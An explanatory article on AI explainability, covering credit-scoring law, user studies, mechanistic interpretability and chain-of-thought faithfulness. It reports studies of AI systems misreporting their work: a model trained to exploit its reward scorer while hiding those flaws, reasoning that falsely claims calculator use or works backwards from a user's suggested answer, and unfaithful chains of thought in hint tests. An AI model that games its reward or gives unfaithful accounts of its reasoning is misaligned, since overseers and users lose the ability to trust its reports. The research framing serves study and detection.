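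Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, studied ensembles, which combine the votes of several models. Checking whether a set of features is sufficient is easy for one linear model and hard for just two voting together. Trees behave better. For a fixed number of trees, most of the explanations they studied stay easy, with a running time that grows roughly as:

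(leaves per tree)^(number of trees)

Three trees with 100 leaves each give a million combinations of leaves, whereas 100 trees with three leaves each give more than 10⁴⁷. A few deep trees are therefore recommended over many shallow ones. This advice is meant to reduce computation, and a person may not find the three large trees any easier to read than the 100 small ones.

The same work shows that SHAP values are very hard to compute for a large voting ensemble of trees. Lundberg and colleagues have a fast and exact method for tree ensembles, but it explains a numerical output that is the sum of the trees' outputs. The method can therefore add up the SHAP values of the separate trees, which does not work for the result of a vote.

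### Allowing some exceptions

Global lists can be shorter if a set of features has to settle most decisions instead of all of them. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) defines this by picking an applicant at random, then another who has the same values for the features in the set. The set is sufficient if the probability that the two get the same decision, averaged over all applicants, is at least a chosen threshold.

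With this definition, a model can have a vast number of minimal global reasons instead of one. But an algorithm that measures the probabilities on a fixed dataset can quickly find one of them for any model that gives its outputs quickly, including a neural network. Finding a minimal local reason for a neural network remains hard even with a fixed dataset.

Adding a feature to the set never lowers the global average probability, so the algorithm can safely discard features one by one until it can remove no more. For a single applicant, however, adding a feature can lower the probability. If the lender refuses 80% of all applicants but only half of those with Ana's income, fixing her income lowers the probability of a refusal from 0.8 to 0.5. An algorithm that discards features one at a time may therefore stop too early and miss a smaller set.

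A shorter list again leaves out the rare case. With the village rule back in force, the lender's strict global list has four features: income, debt, guarantor and village. But two applicants who match on the first three get the same decision at least 99.8% of the time, so the village drops off the list when the required probability is 99%.

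## Do explanations let people check and contest decisions?

The lender's village rule applies too rarely to appear on its shortened global list, but a villager who loses a loan because of it would want to find out and object. European and American law both give her a right to some explanation. How much that right helps her depends on what the lender has to tell her and what people manage to do with explanations.

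### A phone contract for ten euros a month

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by the scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet Austria had breached the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, by not giving the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Vienna court that had to enforce this decision did not know what the company should disclose, so it asked the EU's highest court.

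*The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a legal commentary from cdbf.ch, lists the information the Vienna judges had in mind: the data behind each factor in the score, the mathematical formula, the customer's value on each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The judges also wanted the scores that other people had received under the same rule in the six months before and after. Those scores would have let the customer look for inconsistent treatment, which can't be seen in a single score.

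In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-203/22 that the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used, and how (press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The judges added that it could be appropriate to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because it isn't concise and intelligible.

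The remark about changed data comes close to endorsing counterfactual explanations, and cdbf.ch considers them a good method, citing the article by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell. But the judges offered them as one way of making an explanation understandable, and did not say that a counterfactual alone would always suffice. If Ana's lender told her only that an income of 4 would have been enough, she would not know that it had also used her debt. The main rule therefore seems to require a local explanation as well, and the word "actually" means that this explanation must be faithful, so a plausible story about how lenders usually assess people would not satisfy the rule.

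Companies often object that their scoring method is a trade secret. Under the judgment, a company that objects must give the information to a court or the data protection authority, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. National law may not set a blanket rule that excludes the customer's right when a trade secret is at stake.

### Four people against SCHUFA

The German cases of October 2026 concern SCHUFA, a credit bureau whose scores banks, phone companies and landlords use. Four people had asked SCHUFA how it had calculated their scores. Rijo (2026) reports in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* that each received a letter in 2023 with the stored data and a table of the scores SCHUFA had passed on in the previous twelve months. The table also gave a risk rating for each type of data, such as past payment defaults, recent credit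 applications or the length of the person's credit history, but did not show how SCHUFA combined these ratings.

The Higher Regional Court of Dresden ordered SCHUFA to disclose more. On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, set those judgments aside and sent all four cases back. SCHUFA won the appeals, but under the court's written reasons it must still set out its rating for each data type, and the relative weight it gave to those ratings, where a company's decision really depended on the score. It can't refuse just by calling the method a business secret. Nicolas (2026) notes in *SCHUFA-Urteil*, summarising the court's announcement, that the 2023 letters would not be enough in such a case.

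The federal judges sent the cases back because the right to this fuller explanation arises only when the score plays a decisive part in a decision with serious consequences for the person. The Dresden court now has to check this for each score. It also has to decide how detailed the explanation must be, and the claimants have to reword two requests that the federal judges found too vague. Rijo adds that the judges questioned whether the right covers SCHUFA's "base score", since SCHUFA calculates it only for consumers themselves.

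A customer turned down by a bank can rarely prove how the bank decided. OLG Nürnberg (2025), a decision by another higher regional court, had nevertheless put the burden of proof on the consumer, reasoning that the credit bureau could not see into the bank either. Under the federal judges' ruling, courts will presume that a SCHUFA score was decisive if the company that received it turned the person down soon afterwards. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("Transparency only once it hurts"), calls this the lightning-and-thunder rule. Hesse (2026), in *SCHUFA vor Gericht*, points out that customers therefore don't have to prove how heavily the company relied on the score.

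Hubrig's main criticism is that people who want to know what SCHUFA calculates about them must wait until they have lost a loan or a flat because of it, so the right limits damage instead of preventing it. Austria's Administrative Court also requires that the score played a decisive role, according to a ruling on gesetzefinden.at (2026).

Limiting explanations to people who were refused also matters for detecting bias. In the law school example, the network's use of race became visible only when someone compared several students' counterfactuals. If only refused people can demand explanations, anyone who collects those explanations will have none from approved people to compare them with.

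Explaining how a model weighs its data is also complicated. In the lender's formula, debt has no single weight because its effect depends on the guarantor. The lender could state the whole rule (a global explanation) or give the weight that applied to Ana (a local explanation).

### What the AI Act and American law add

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. Anyone seriously affected by such a decision can ask the organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This is a local explanation, with some information about the procedure around the model. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide it, so it may be mainly useful when a person makes the final decision. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the date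 of application. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main requirements for high-risk systems.

American lenders have had a narrower duty for decades. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must state the specific principal reasons, or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Saying that she did not reach the pass mark is not specific enough. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, or what would have changed the outcome. The duty to give reasons does not depend on the regulator's guidance about algorithms.

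The official commentary on Regulation B lets a lender choose the reasons it gives by comparing the applicant with everyone who applied or with people who only just passed. These groups serve as baselines, as in attribution methods, and can produce different reasons. Compared with all applicants, Ana's only shortfall is the missing guarantor. If people who only just pass typically have her income, no guarantor and a debt of 2, her only shortfall is her debt. A letter giving either reason would be accurate, but which one she received would affect what she tried to fix.

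The American rule works well for the villager. The 10-point deduction is far larger than anything else in her application, so her address should come first on the list under either comparison. A local explanation can expose a rare rule that a global summary leaves out, if the person affected by the rule asks for one.

### Predicting a model and spotting its mistakes

The experiments below date from 2020 to 2024, and their results may not hold for newer AI systems. Someone who understands a model should be able to predict its outputs. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) tested this in experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model that used either two features or eight. Some saw the model's weights and others saw only its outputs. Each participant guessed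 what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model predicted its outputs better, but they did not follow its advice more closely when that would have helped them. On unusual apartments, where the model made large mistakes, seeing the weights made people worse at correcting it. The researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded them. The weights were a complete and faithful global explanation, so poor faithfulness cannot account for these failures.

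*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested mainly local explanations, using film reviews and tabular data about people's incomes. In one test, participants studied cases with explanations, then predicted the model's output for new cases without explanations. In another, they saw an explanation of one case and predicted what the model would do with an altered version. LIME clearly helped with the tabular data, raising participants' accuracy by about 11 percentage points. Most other combinations of method and data showed no clear benefit, and participants' ratings of an explanation did not predict whether it helped them.

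Doctors have trouble spotting a model's mistakes even in their own field. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73% accurate. A model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for instance towards diagnosing pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When heatmaps showed which parts of the X-ray the biased model relied on, accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without AI. The difference between these two drops was not statistically significant, although the heatmaps often pointed to areas with no bearing on the diagnosis.

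### Deciding better

An explanation could still be useful if it helped people make better decisions. Gagan Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, using tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that each could contribute. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone. Adding explanations brought no further improvement, but made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

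Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Adding an explanation from the AI made no significant difference to this gap. These results are averages across many kinds of task and explanation, so some explanations may still help with some tasks.

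Direct comparisons between kinds of explanation are harder to find. Lee and Chew (2023) compared counterfactuals with highlighted features when seven therapists and ten laypeople used an AI to help assess stroke patients' movements. Counterfactuals reduced reliance on the AI's wrong answers by 21% compared with highlighted features, perhaps because they make people think about what a different answer would look like. With only 17 participants, the study is too small to be conclusive.

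### Can an explanation show that a decision was wrong?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help people decide only when they make it easier to check the AI's answer. If an AI draws a path through a maze, anyone can follow the line and see whether it reaches the exit. A list of important features doesn't allow such a check, because it describes how the model reached its answer without showing whether the answer is right.

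Suppose a second applicant to Ana's lender has the same income and debt as Ana and, like her, no guarantor. The lender refuses both, although Ana would have repaid the loan and he would not. Any explanation calculated from the model and their data is the same for both applicants, so it cannot show that only one refusal was a mistake. This is true of attributions, counterfactuals and the full formula, and better explanation methods would not change it.

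But people can contest a decision without proving that the prediction was wrong. If an explanation mentions Ana's debt, she may notice that the figure in her file is wrong. If a counterfactual shows that a different race would have changed the result, she may have grounds for a discrimination complaint. And if the lender deducts points for living in a certain village, a resident can argue that the rule is unreasonable even if it makes the lender's predictions more accurate. Each objection needs a fact from outside the model, such as a bank statement, a law or knowledge of the village, and people can use the explanation to work out which fact to look for.

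People also value the chance to object for its own sake. In a study of loan decisions with 267 participants, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) found that explanations made people feel more fairly informed, while being able to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. The study measured perceptions, not whether appeals succeeded.

### When the lender writes the explanation

The party that explains a disputed decision usually wants it to stand. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that this makes the freedom to choose an explanation method and its settings a serious problem. The lender can pick whichever baseline produces the most convenient reasons for refusing Ana, and she cannot prove that another choice would have been better.

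A dishonest lender could go further and design a model to hide its discrimination from explanation methods. LIME and SHAP both query a model about invented cases, many of which look unlike real people. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) exploited this by building classifiers that discriminated by race or sex on realistic cases but used a harmless rule on unrealistic ones. The explanations then largely reflected the harmless rule.

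Ana could not detect this from her letter. A court or authority that obtained the model could run it on real applications, change one feature at a time and compare the results with what the lender told her. The Austrian judgment offers a way to do this, since a company that claims trade secrecy must give the protected information to a court or authority.

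## How do the three levels apply to language models?

A court could check the lender's model by changing one feature at a time, because the model has only three. A large language model, which is a neural network trained to continue text, has no short list of features to change. Suppose the lender replaced its formula with a language model that reads Ana's letter of application. The letter could contain anything, and any word in it might affect the decision.

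It is also harder to decide which output to explain. The formula gives one number, but a language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A 300-token reply takes 300 predictions, each depending on the tokens before it. SHAP divides up a single number, so an analyst would have to explain each prediction separately or devise one score for the whole reply.

Unlike a formula, a language model can also write an explanation of its own decision. That explanation comes from the same process as the rest of its text, so it may be plausible without being faithful to how the model reached the decision.

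*Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) divides the field into local explanations of particular outputs and mechanistic interpretability, which studies a model's inner workings. An earlier review it summarises treats mechanistic explanations as global, but some of the best-known mechanistic work explains a single word of output.

### Neurons, learned features and circuits

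A **neuron** is a single computing unit inside a neural network, with one activation value per input position. The obvious way to interpret a network is to find out what makes each neuron active. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) recounts that researchers did this by hand in 2015 and 2016 and found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length.

However, many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things, though researchers disagree about how many do. A common explanation, called superposition, is that a model that represents more concepts than it has neurons must spread each concept over many of them.

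A **sparse autoencoder** is a tool for separating the concepts again. It is a second network, which researchers train to rebuild the first network's activations from a large set of components, with only a few active at once. Training minimises:

(activations − rebuilt activations)² + λ × (penalty for active components)

The first term penalises a poor copy, the second penalises using many components, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers call the components features. These features are learned, unlike income, debt and guarantor, which the lender chose in advance. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers were extracting learned features from models with billions of parameters by mid-2024.

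A **circuit** is a small part of a neural network that carries out an identifiable piece of the network's computation. It can consist of neurons or learned features, together with the connections between them.

### A catalogue of parts

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They used 30 million learned features, which they obtained with a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. A transcoder imitates what a part of the network does to its input, so researchers can follow how one learned feature affects the next. To label a feature, they looked at passages of text that activate it and described what the passages had in common.

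A catalogue of such labels is a partial global explanation, because each entry describes what one part of the model responds to in any text. It can reveal things that the model's output does not. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. The training also penalised the model for mentioning these flaws, so asking it about them would have been little use. One learned feature represented the flaws. It was active in all 100 test prompts when they were formatted as a conversation with a user, but in only one when they were not.

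One of the flaws was a preference for poems with an extra verse about the poem. Suppressing the features related to the flaws lowered the probability of such a verse from about 48% to about 12%. Because the researchers already knew what they were looking for, they could recognise the feature much more easily among the 10 million they had extracted from this model.

A catalogue is still far from a full account of a model. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced the neurons of a small 18-layer model with learned features and compared the substitute's predictions with the original's. They tested only passages where the original model was right but less than 80% confident, and the two models had the same most likely next token in 50% of them. In the terms used for the lender's model, the substitute is a global surrogate with low fidelity.

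A list of parts also doesn't show how the parts work together. Ameisen and colleagues can estimate connections between learned features that hold for every prompt, but these are often harder to interpret than the connections for one prompt because unrelated features interfere with each other. The features' labels can also mislead. One of the Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku responds to text about law and government there, but the model also uses it to answer a geography question. A feature's meaning depends on the rest of the model, as with the extra room in Molnar's house-price model.

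### Tracing one answer

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might first work out that Dallas is in Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. Lindsey and colleagues investigated this with an **attribution graph**, a diagram of the learned features that contribute to one token of output and of how they affect each other. They build it in five steps:

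1. They run the model on the prompt and record its activations.
2. They substitute learned features for the neurons and add a correction wherever the features fail to reproduce the originals. They also hold fixed the model's attention patterns, which control how information moves between tokens. The substitute then gives exactly the same output as the model on this prompt.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one, which is its activation multiplied by the strength of the connection.
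4. They remove whatever has little influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of features and other nodes in the graph to a tenth, while explaining about 20% less of the behaviour.
5. They group related features by hand and give each group a label.

In the resulting graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while "capital" features activate features that promote naming a capital. Both paths lead to features that promote the word "Austin". The graph also has a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to combine two-step reasoning with a shortcut.

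The substitute matches the model's output by construction, so the match is not evidence that the graph is faithful. Lindsey and colleagues therefore tested the graph on the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features became less active and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, taken from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, the model answered "Sacramento".

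This last test is a counterfactual about the model's internal representations rather than its input. Changing the prompt to "Oakland" could also have produced "Sacramento", but it would not have shown whether the model represents the U.S. state as an intermediate step.

The method worked on this prompt, but Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from the successes. Even those examples cover only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Because the method holds attention fixed, it cannot explain why the model moved information from one token to another. Anthropic estimates that a person needs a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of tens of words. In May 2025, Anthropic released software for making these graphs for models whose weights are public, so outsiders can now try the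 method (Anthropic, 2025).

An attribution graph also explains just one token. To explain why a language model refused Ana, an analyst would have to choose a token that stands for the decision. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually starts its refusals of dangerous requests with "I apologize", so Lindsey and colleagues traced the word "I" to explain those refusals.

### The chain of thought

A **chain of thought** is the reasoning text a language model writes before its answer. It looks like a local explanation of the whole answer. A person can read it in minutes instead of spending hours reconstructing an explanation.

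Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to check whether Claude 3.5 Haiku's written reasoning matched its computation in three examples. In one, the model had to find the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed that it used the square root of 64, as it had written. In another, which required the cosine of 23,423, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, although the method could have missed one.

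In the third example, the model had to multiply the same cosine by 5, and the user said he had worked it out by hand and got 4. The graph showed the model working backwards, dividing 4 by 5 and presenting 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the model's reasoning changed to reach the new one.

Such graphs are too slow for testing thousands of answers, so most researchers use hints instead. The hint test works as follows:

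1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer changes to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The score is:

Faithfulness rate = (changed answers that acknowledge the hint) / (all answers changed to the hinted option)

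Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this test with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the rate was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, two models trained to reason at length before answering. The unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so detail was not a sign of honesty.

Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Models acknowledged a hint about unauthorised access to the answer key in 79.4% of cases, but a hint about their own supposed earlier answer in only 35.5%.

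These higher figures do not show that models have become more faithful since Chen's study. For DeepSeek-R1, which both studies tested, Young found a rate of 74.8%, compared with 39% in Chen's study. He attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. The measured rate also depends on the judge. A language model acting as judge classified 53.9% of chains of thought as acknowledging the professor hint, while a procedure that first searched for key phrases classified 97.3% that way. A search for key phrases will count a chain of thought as faithful even if it mentions the professor and then gives an unrelated reason for agreeing with him.

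Someone who sees only the final answer learns even less. In a rougher keyword count, Young found an acknowledgment in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. If Ana's lender used such a model and sent her only the final answer, the letter could leave out a factor that the chain of thought mentioned.

The test has other weaknesses. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that language models can give different answers to the same input, so a single run is not definitive evidence. Some answers may have switched to the hinted option by chance, in which case the hint had no influence for the model to acknowledge. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) adds that such hints sway newer models less often, which leaves researchers with fewer cases to score.

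A multiple-choice question with a hint is also an unusual use of reasoning, because the model can give the hinted answer without reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to do the task, and another in which models often kept writing out reasoning long after they had settled on an answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that even without hints, models trained to reason at length were not entirely faithful, although they were generally more faithful than others.

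As of November 2026, no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests for its models, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI report some results but measure faithfulness differently, and Google DeepMind does not systematically include any in its safety framework reports. Buyers therefore cannot directly compare the companies' published figures.

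### Asking a model for its own counterfactual

A counterfactual for a language model is as easy to check as one for the lender's formula, but a good one is hard to find because there are too many possible edits to try them all. A tempting shortcut is to ask the model which change would have reversed its answer.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested this on seven models, including Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. They used three small tables of data, which they turned into sentences:

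- **Income:** does a person of a given age and education earn more than $50,000? (1,920 cases)
- **House prices:** does a house with a given area and number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors cost more than $1.5 million? (1,600 cases)
- **Heart disease:** does a patient of a given age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol level have it? (1,936 cases)

Each table contained every combination of the values allowed. The researchers collected the model's answer to every case, so they knew exactly where its answers changed and which counterfactual was nearest. They then asked the model to edit each case so that its own answer would be different, and submitted the edited case in a fresh conversation to see whether the answer changed. For valid edits, they also measured the overshoot:

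Excess distance = distance to the model's edit − distance to the nearest counterfactual

A value of 1 is the greatest distance between any two cases in the table.

When the researchers asked only for a counterfactual, the models' edits were usually valid but much too large. All of o3's edits changed its answer. But in 46% of the cases where it had to raise a house's price above $1.5 million, it chose the largest house in the table, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. Across all models and tables, only 2.9% of the edits were the nearest counterfactual.

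The researchers then asked for the smallest edit that would work and explained how they would measure size. The models now usually changed too little. On the income table, the average share of valid edits fell from 97% to 36%. For o3, it fell from 100% to around 40%, although its valid edits were very close to the nearest counterfactual:

| o3's edits | Excess distance, any edit | Excess distance, smallest edit | Nearest found, any edit | Nearest found, smallest edit |
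|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.16 | 0.02 | 4.3% | 26.2% |
| House prices | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0% | 23.9% |
| Heart disease | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0% | 17.5% |

If Ana's lender relied on such a model, she might hear that she would have got the loan with no debt and a monthly income of 20,000 euros, which is true but useless. If she asked for the smallest change, she might hear that an income of 3,100 euros would have been enough, but she could raise her income to that level and be refused again.

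Inconsistent answers do not explain the failures. The researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91.4% of its invalid edits failed under every wording. More capable models and models that reasoned at length did not do clearly better.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues reached a more favourable result in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (September 2026). They tested ten models from the older Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with between 1 billion and more than 70 billion parameters. The models judged whether a film review was positive and how two sentences were logically related. Larger models were much better at editing a text so that their own answer changed. The share of successful edits rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in size, and most edits stayed close to the original text.

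The two studies measured closeness differently. Kalyvas and colleagues compared each edit with the original text, because nobody can list every possible film review and find the nearest one that would change the answer. An edit can therefore leave most of a review intact and still be larger than necessary. The tasks may also explain part of the difference. Replacing "terrible" with "great" can easily change a judgment about a review, but no single word determines a house price.

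Both studies found that rewording the request can improve one quality of a counterfactual while worsening another. When Kalyvas and colleagues had models first identify the key evidence for their answer and then edit it, the edits became smaller and matched human judgments of the evidence better, but they changed the answer less often, which made the explanations less faithful. Both studies also conclude that people should test a model's counterfactual before accepting it. An earlier study, *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024), similarly found that the faithfulness of counterfactuals and other self-explanations depended heavily on the model and the dataset.

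### Do self-explanations help predict a model?

A self-explanation that misses the exact point where an answer changes may still convey roughly how the model decides. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested this on 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Each model answered a question, for example whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Other language models then predicted its answer for a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

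Gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for example, the gain is 9 points out of a possible 30, or 30%.

Across 7,000 pairs of questions, every model's explanations helped, with average gains of 11% to 37%. The average was highest for questions about diabetes, at 43%, and lowest for moral dilemmas, at 6%. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car run over four men instead of swerving into four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer.

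A plausible explanation might help with prediction even if it had nothing to do with the model's real reasoning. The researchers therefore replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped more, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the Claude models, the gain was 30.2% with their own explanations and 28.0% with those of other models. This suggests that self-explanations contain some information that other models lack, but other models' explanations provided most of the same benefit.

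People may benefit less than the predicting models did. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict how GPT-4, by then an old model, would answer follow-up questions. Seeing its explanations raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also applied to the follow-up question. In other cases, a convincing but irrelevant detail led people to abandon a correct prediction.

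## Why would a more accurate model be harder to interpret?

Anyone can read the lender's formula in a minute, but a person needs hours to trace why even a small language model wrote a single word. Many researchers think the models that predict best are bound to be the hardest to understand. The argument for this starts from a mathematical fact about the best models that could exist, but the models people actually train may be different.

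### Breiman's grades and DARPA's chart

An influential version of the claim comes from Leo Breiman, the inventor of random forests. In his 2001 essay *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, he criticised statisticians for assuming a simple model of how their data arose, and urged them to use whatever algorithm predicted well. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and random forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction.

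The best-known chart of the trade-off comes from the explainable AI programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. It shows deep learning as the best-performing and least explainable method, and decision trees near the opposite end. The chart appears not to be based on data, since its axes have no numbers and it names no dataset. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) reprint it in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* and remark that nobody had yet formally studied how much accuracy is lost by requiring a model to be interpretable.

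Even Caruana and colleagues, who build readable models, wrote in their pneumonia paper that accuracy often has to be traded for intelligibility. Yet their own readable model was slightly more accurate than a random forest.

### A larger class contains a model at least as good

Suppose the lender wants a decision tree that asks at most three questions in a row, so that its clerks can follow it. Every such tree also belongs to the larger class of trees that ask at most twenty. If the best short tree is wrong about 12% of applicants, the larger class must contain a tree that is wrong about 12% or fewer. In general:

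lowest error in the larger class ≤ lowest error in the restricted class

This holds for any definition of interpretability, as long as the interpretable models are a subset of the models the lender would otherwise consider. It would also hold if the lender banned every tree that starts with a question about income, so it has little to do with interpretability itself.

An interpretable model can also be as accurate as one that is hard to interpret. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) points out that a trade-off arises only if none of the accurate models is interpretable. In that case, requiring an interpretable model means accepting lower accuracy.

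### What training adds to the error

A lender cannot simply pick the best model in a class. It has records of a limited number of past borrowers, and training finds a model that fits those borrowers, including their accidental quirks. The error on new applicants therefore has three parts:

error = unavoidable error + approximation error + estimation error

Unavoidable error remains even for a perfect model, because two applicants with identical data may behave differently. Approximation error is the additional error of the best model in the class. Estimation error is what the lender loses because training on a limited sample finds a worse model than that. (Dziugaite and colleagues count the unavoidable part as approximation error, which makes no difference when comparing two classes.)

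The restricted class can never have the lower approximation error, but it often has the lower estimation error, because a less flexible model has less scope to fit quirks. Some made-up figures show how this can decide the outcome:

| Class and amount of data | Unavoidable | Approximation | Estimation | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible, less data | 10% | 0% | 4% | 14% |
| Restricted, less data | 10% | 2% | 1% | 13% |
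| Flexible, more data | 10% | 0% | 1% | 11% |
| Restricted, more data | 10% | 2% | 0.25% | 12.25% |

With less data, the restriction adds 2 points of approximation error but removes 3 points of estimation error, so the readable model is more accurate. With more data, it still adds 2 points of approximation error but removes only 0.75 points of estimation error, so the unrestricted model is more accurate.

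How much more data this takes depends on how fast estimation error shrinks. Dziugaite and colleagues use a standard result for models that fit the training data as well as their class allows. With probability at least 1 − δ:

estimation error ≤ constant × √((VC dimension + log(1/δ)) / number of examples)

The VC dimension measures the flexibility of a class of models as the largest number of cases for which the class can produce every possible combination of yes and no answers. If estimation error shrinks at the rate of this bound, the two classes in the table perform equally well at 2.25 times the original data, and reaching the final figures takes 16 times the original data.

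The bound describes the worst case, and actual models can do much better. If the flexible class contains a nearly perfect model, its estimation error may shrink in proportion to the number of examples rather than its square root, which can eliminate the restricted class's advantage. Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023), in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, also cite theoretical work suggesting that neural networks often avoid overfitting even with more parameters than training examples. Using a simpler class instead of such networks may reduce estimation error very little.

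Finding an interpretable model can also take more computing time. Dziugaite and colleagues describe rules that join three lists of conditions with "or", such as "approve if (high income and no debt) or (guarantor and steady job) or (homeowner and over 30)". Under a common assumption in computer science, finding an accurate rule of this form is infeasible for large problems, even if the data follow such a rule exactly. It becomes feasible if the program can instead return a long list of conditions that must all hold, each made of three parts joined by "or". With 20 yes-or-no features, the program can choose from up to 64,000 such conditions. A lender's software may therefore be able to find only an unreadable rule, even when a short and perfectly accurate one exists.

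### Many models that are almost as good

Both sides of the debate can cite Breiman's 2001 essay, because it also describes the Rashomon effect, in which many different models predict about equally well. Breiman often saw this pattern in data and named it after the 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes.

For a class of models and a margin θ, the formal definition is:

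Rashomon set = all models in the class with error ≤ (error of the best model in the class) + θ

The error is usually measured on the training data. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, call the set's share of the whole model class the Rashomon ratio. They argue that a large set probably contains a simple model, and that analysts can learn this before searching for one.

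The argument starts with an idealised case in which the simple models are a random draw from a class of 100,000 models. If 1% of the class is nearly as good as the best model, 526 simple models are enough to give at least a 99% chance that the best of them performs about as well as the best model overall. If only 0.1% is that good, it takes 5,156.

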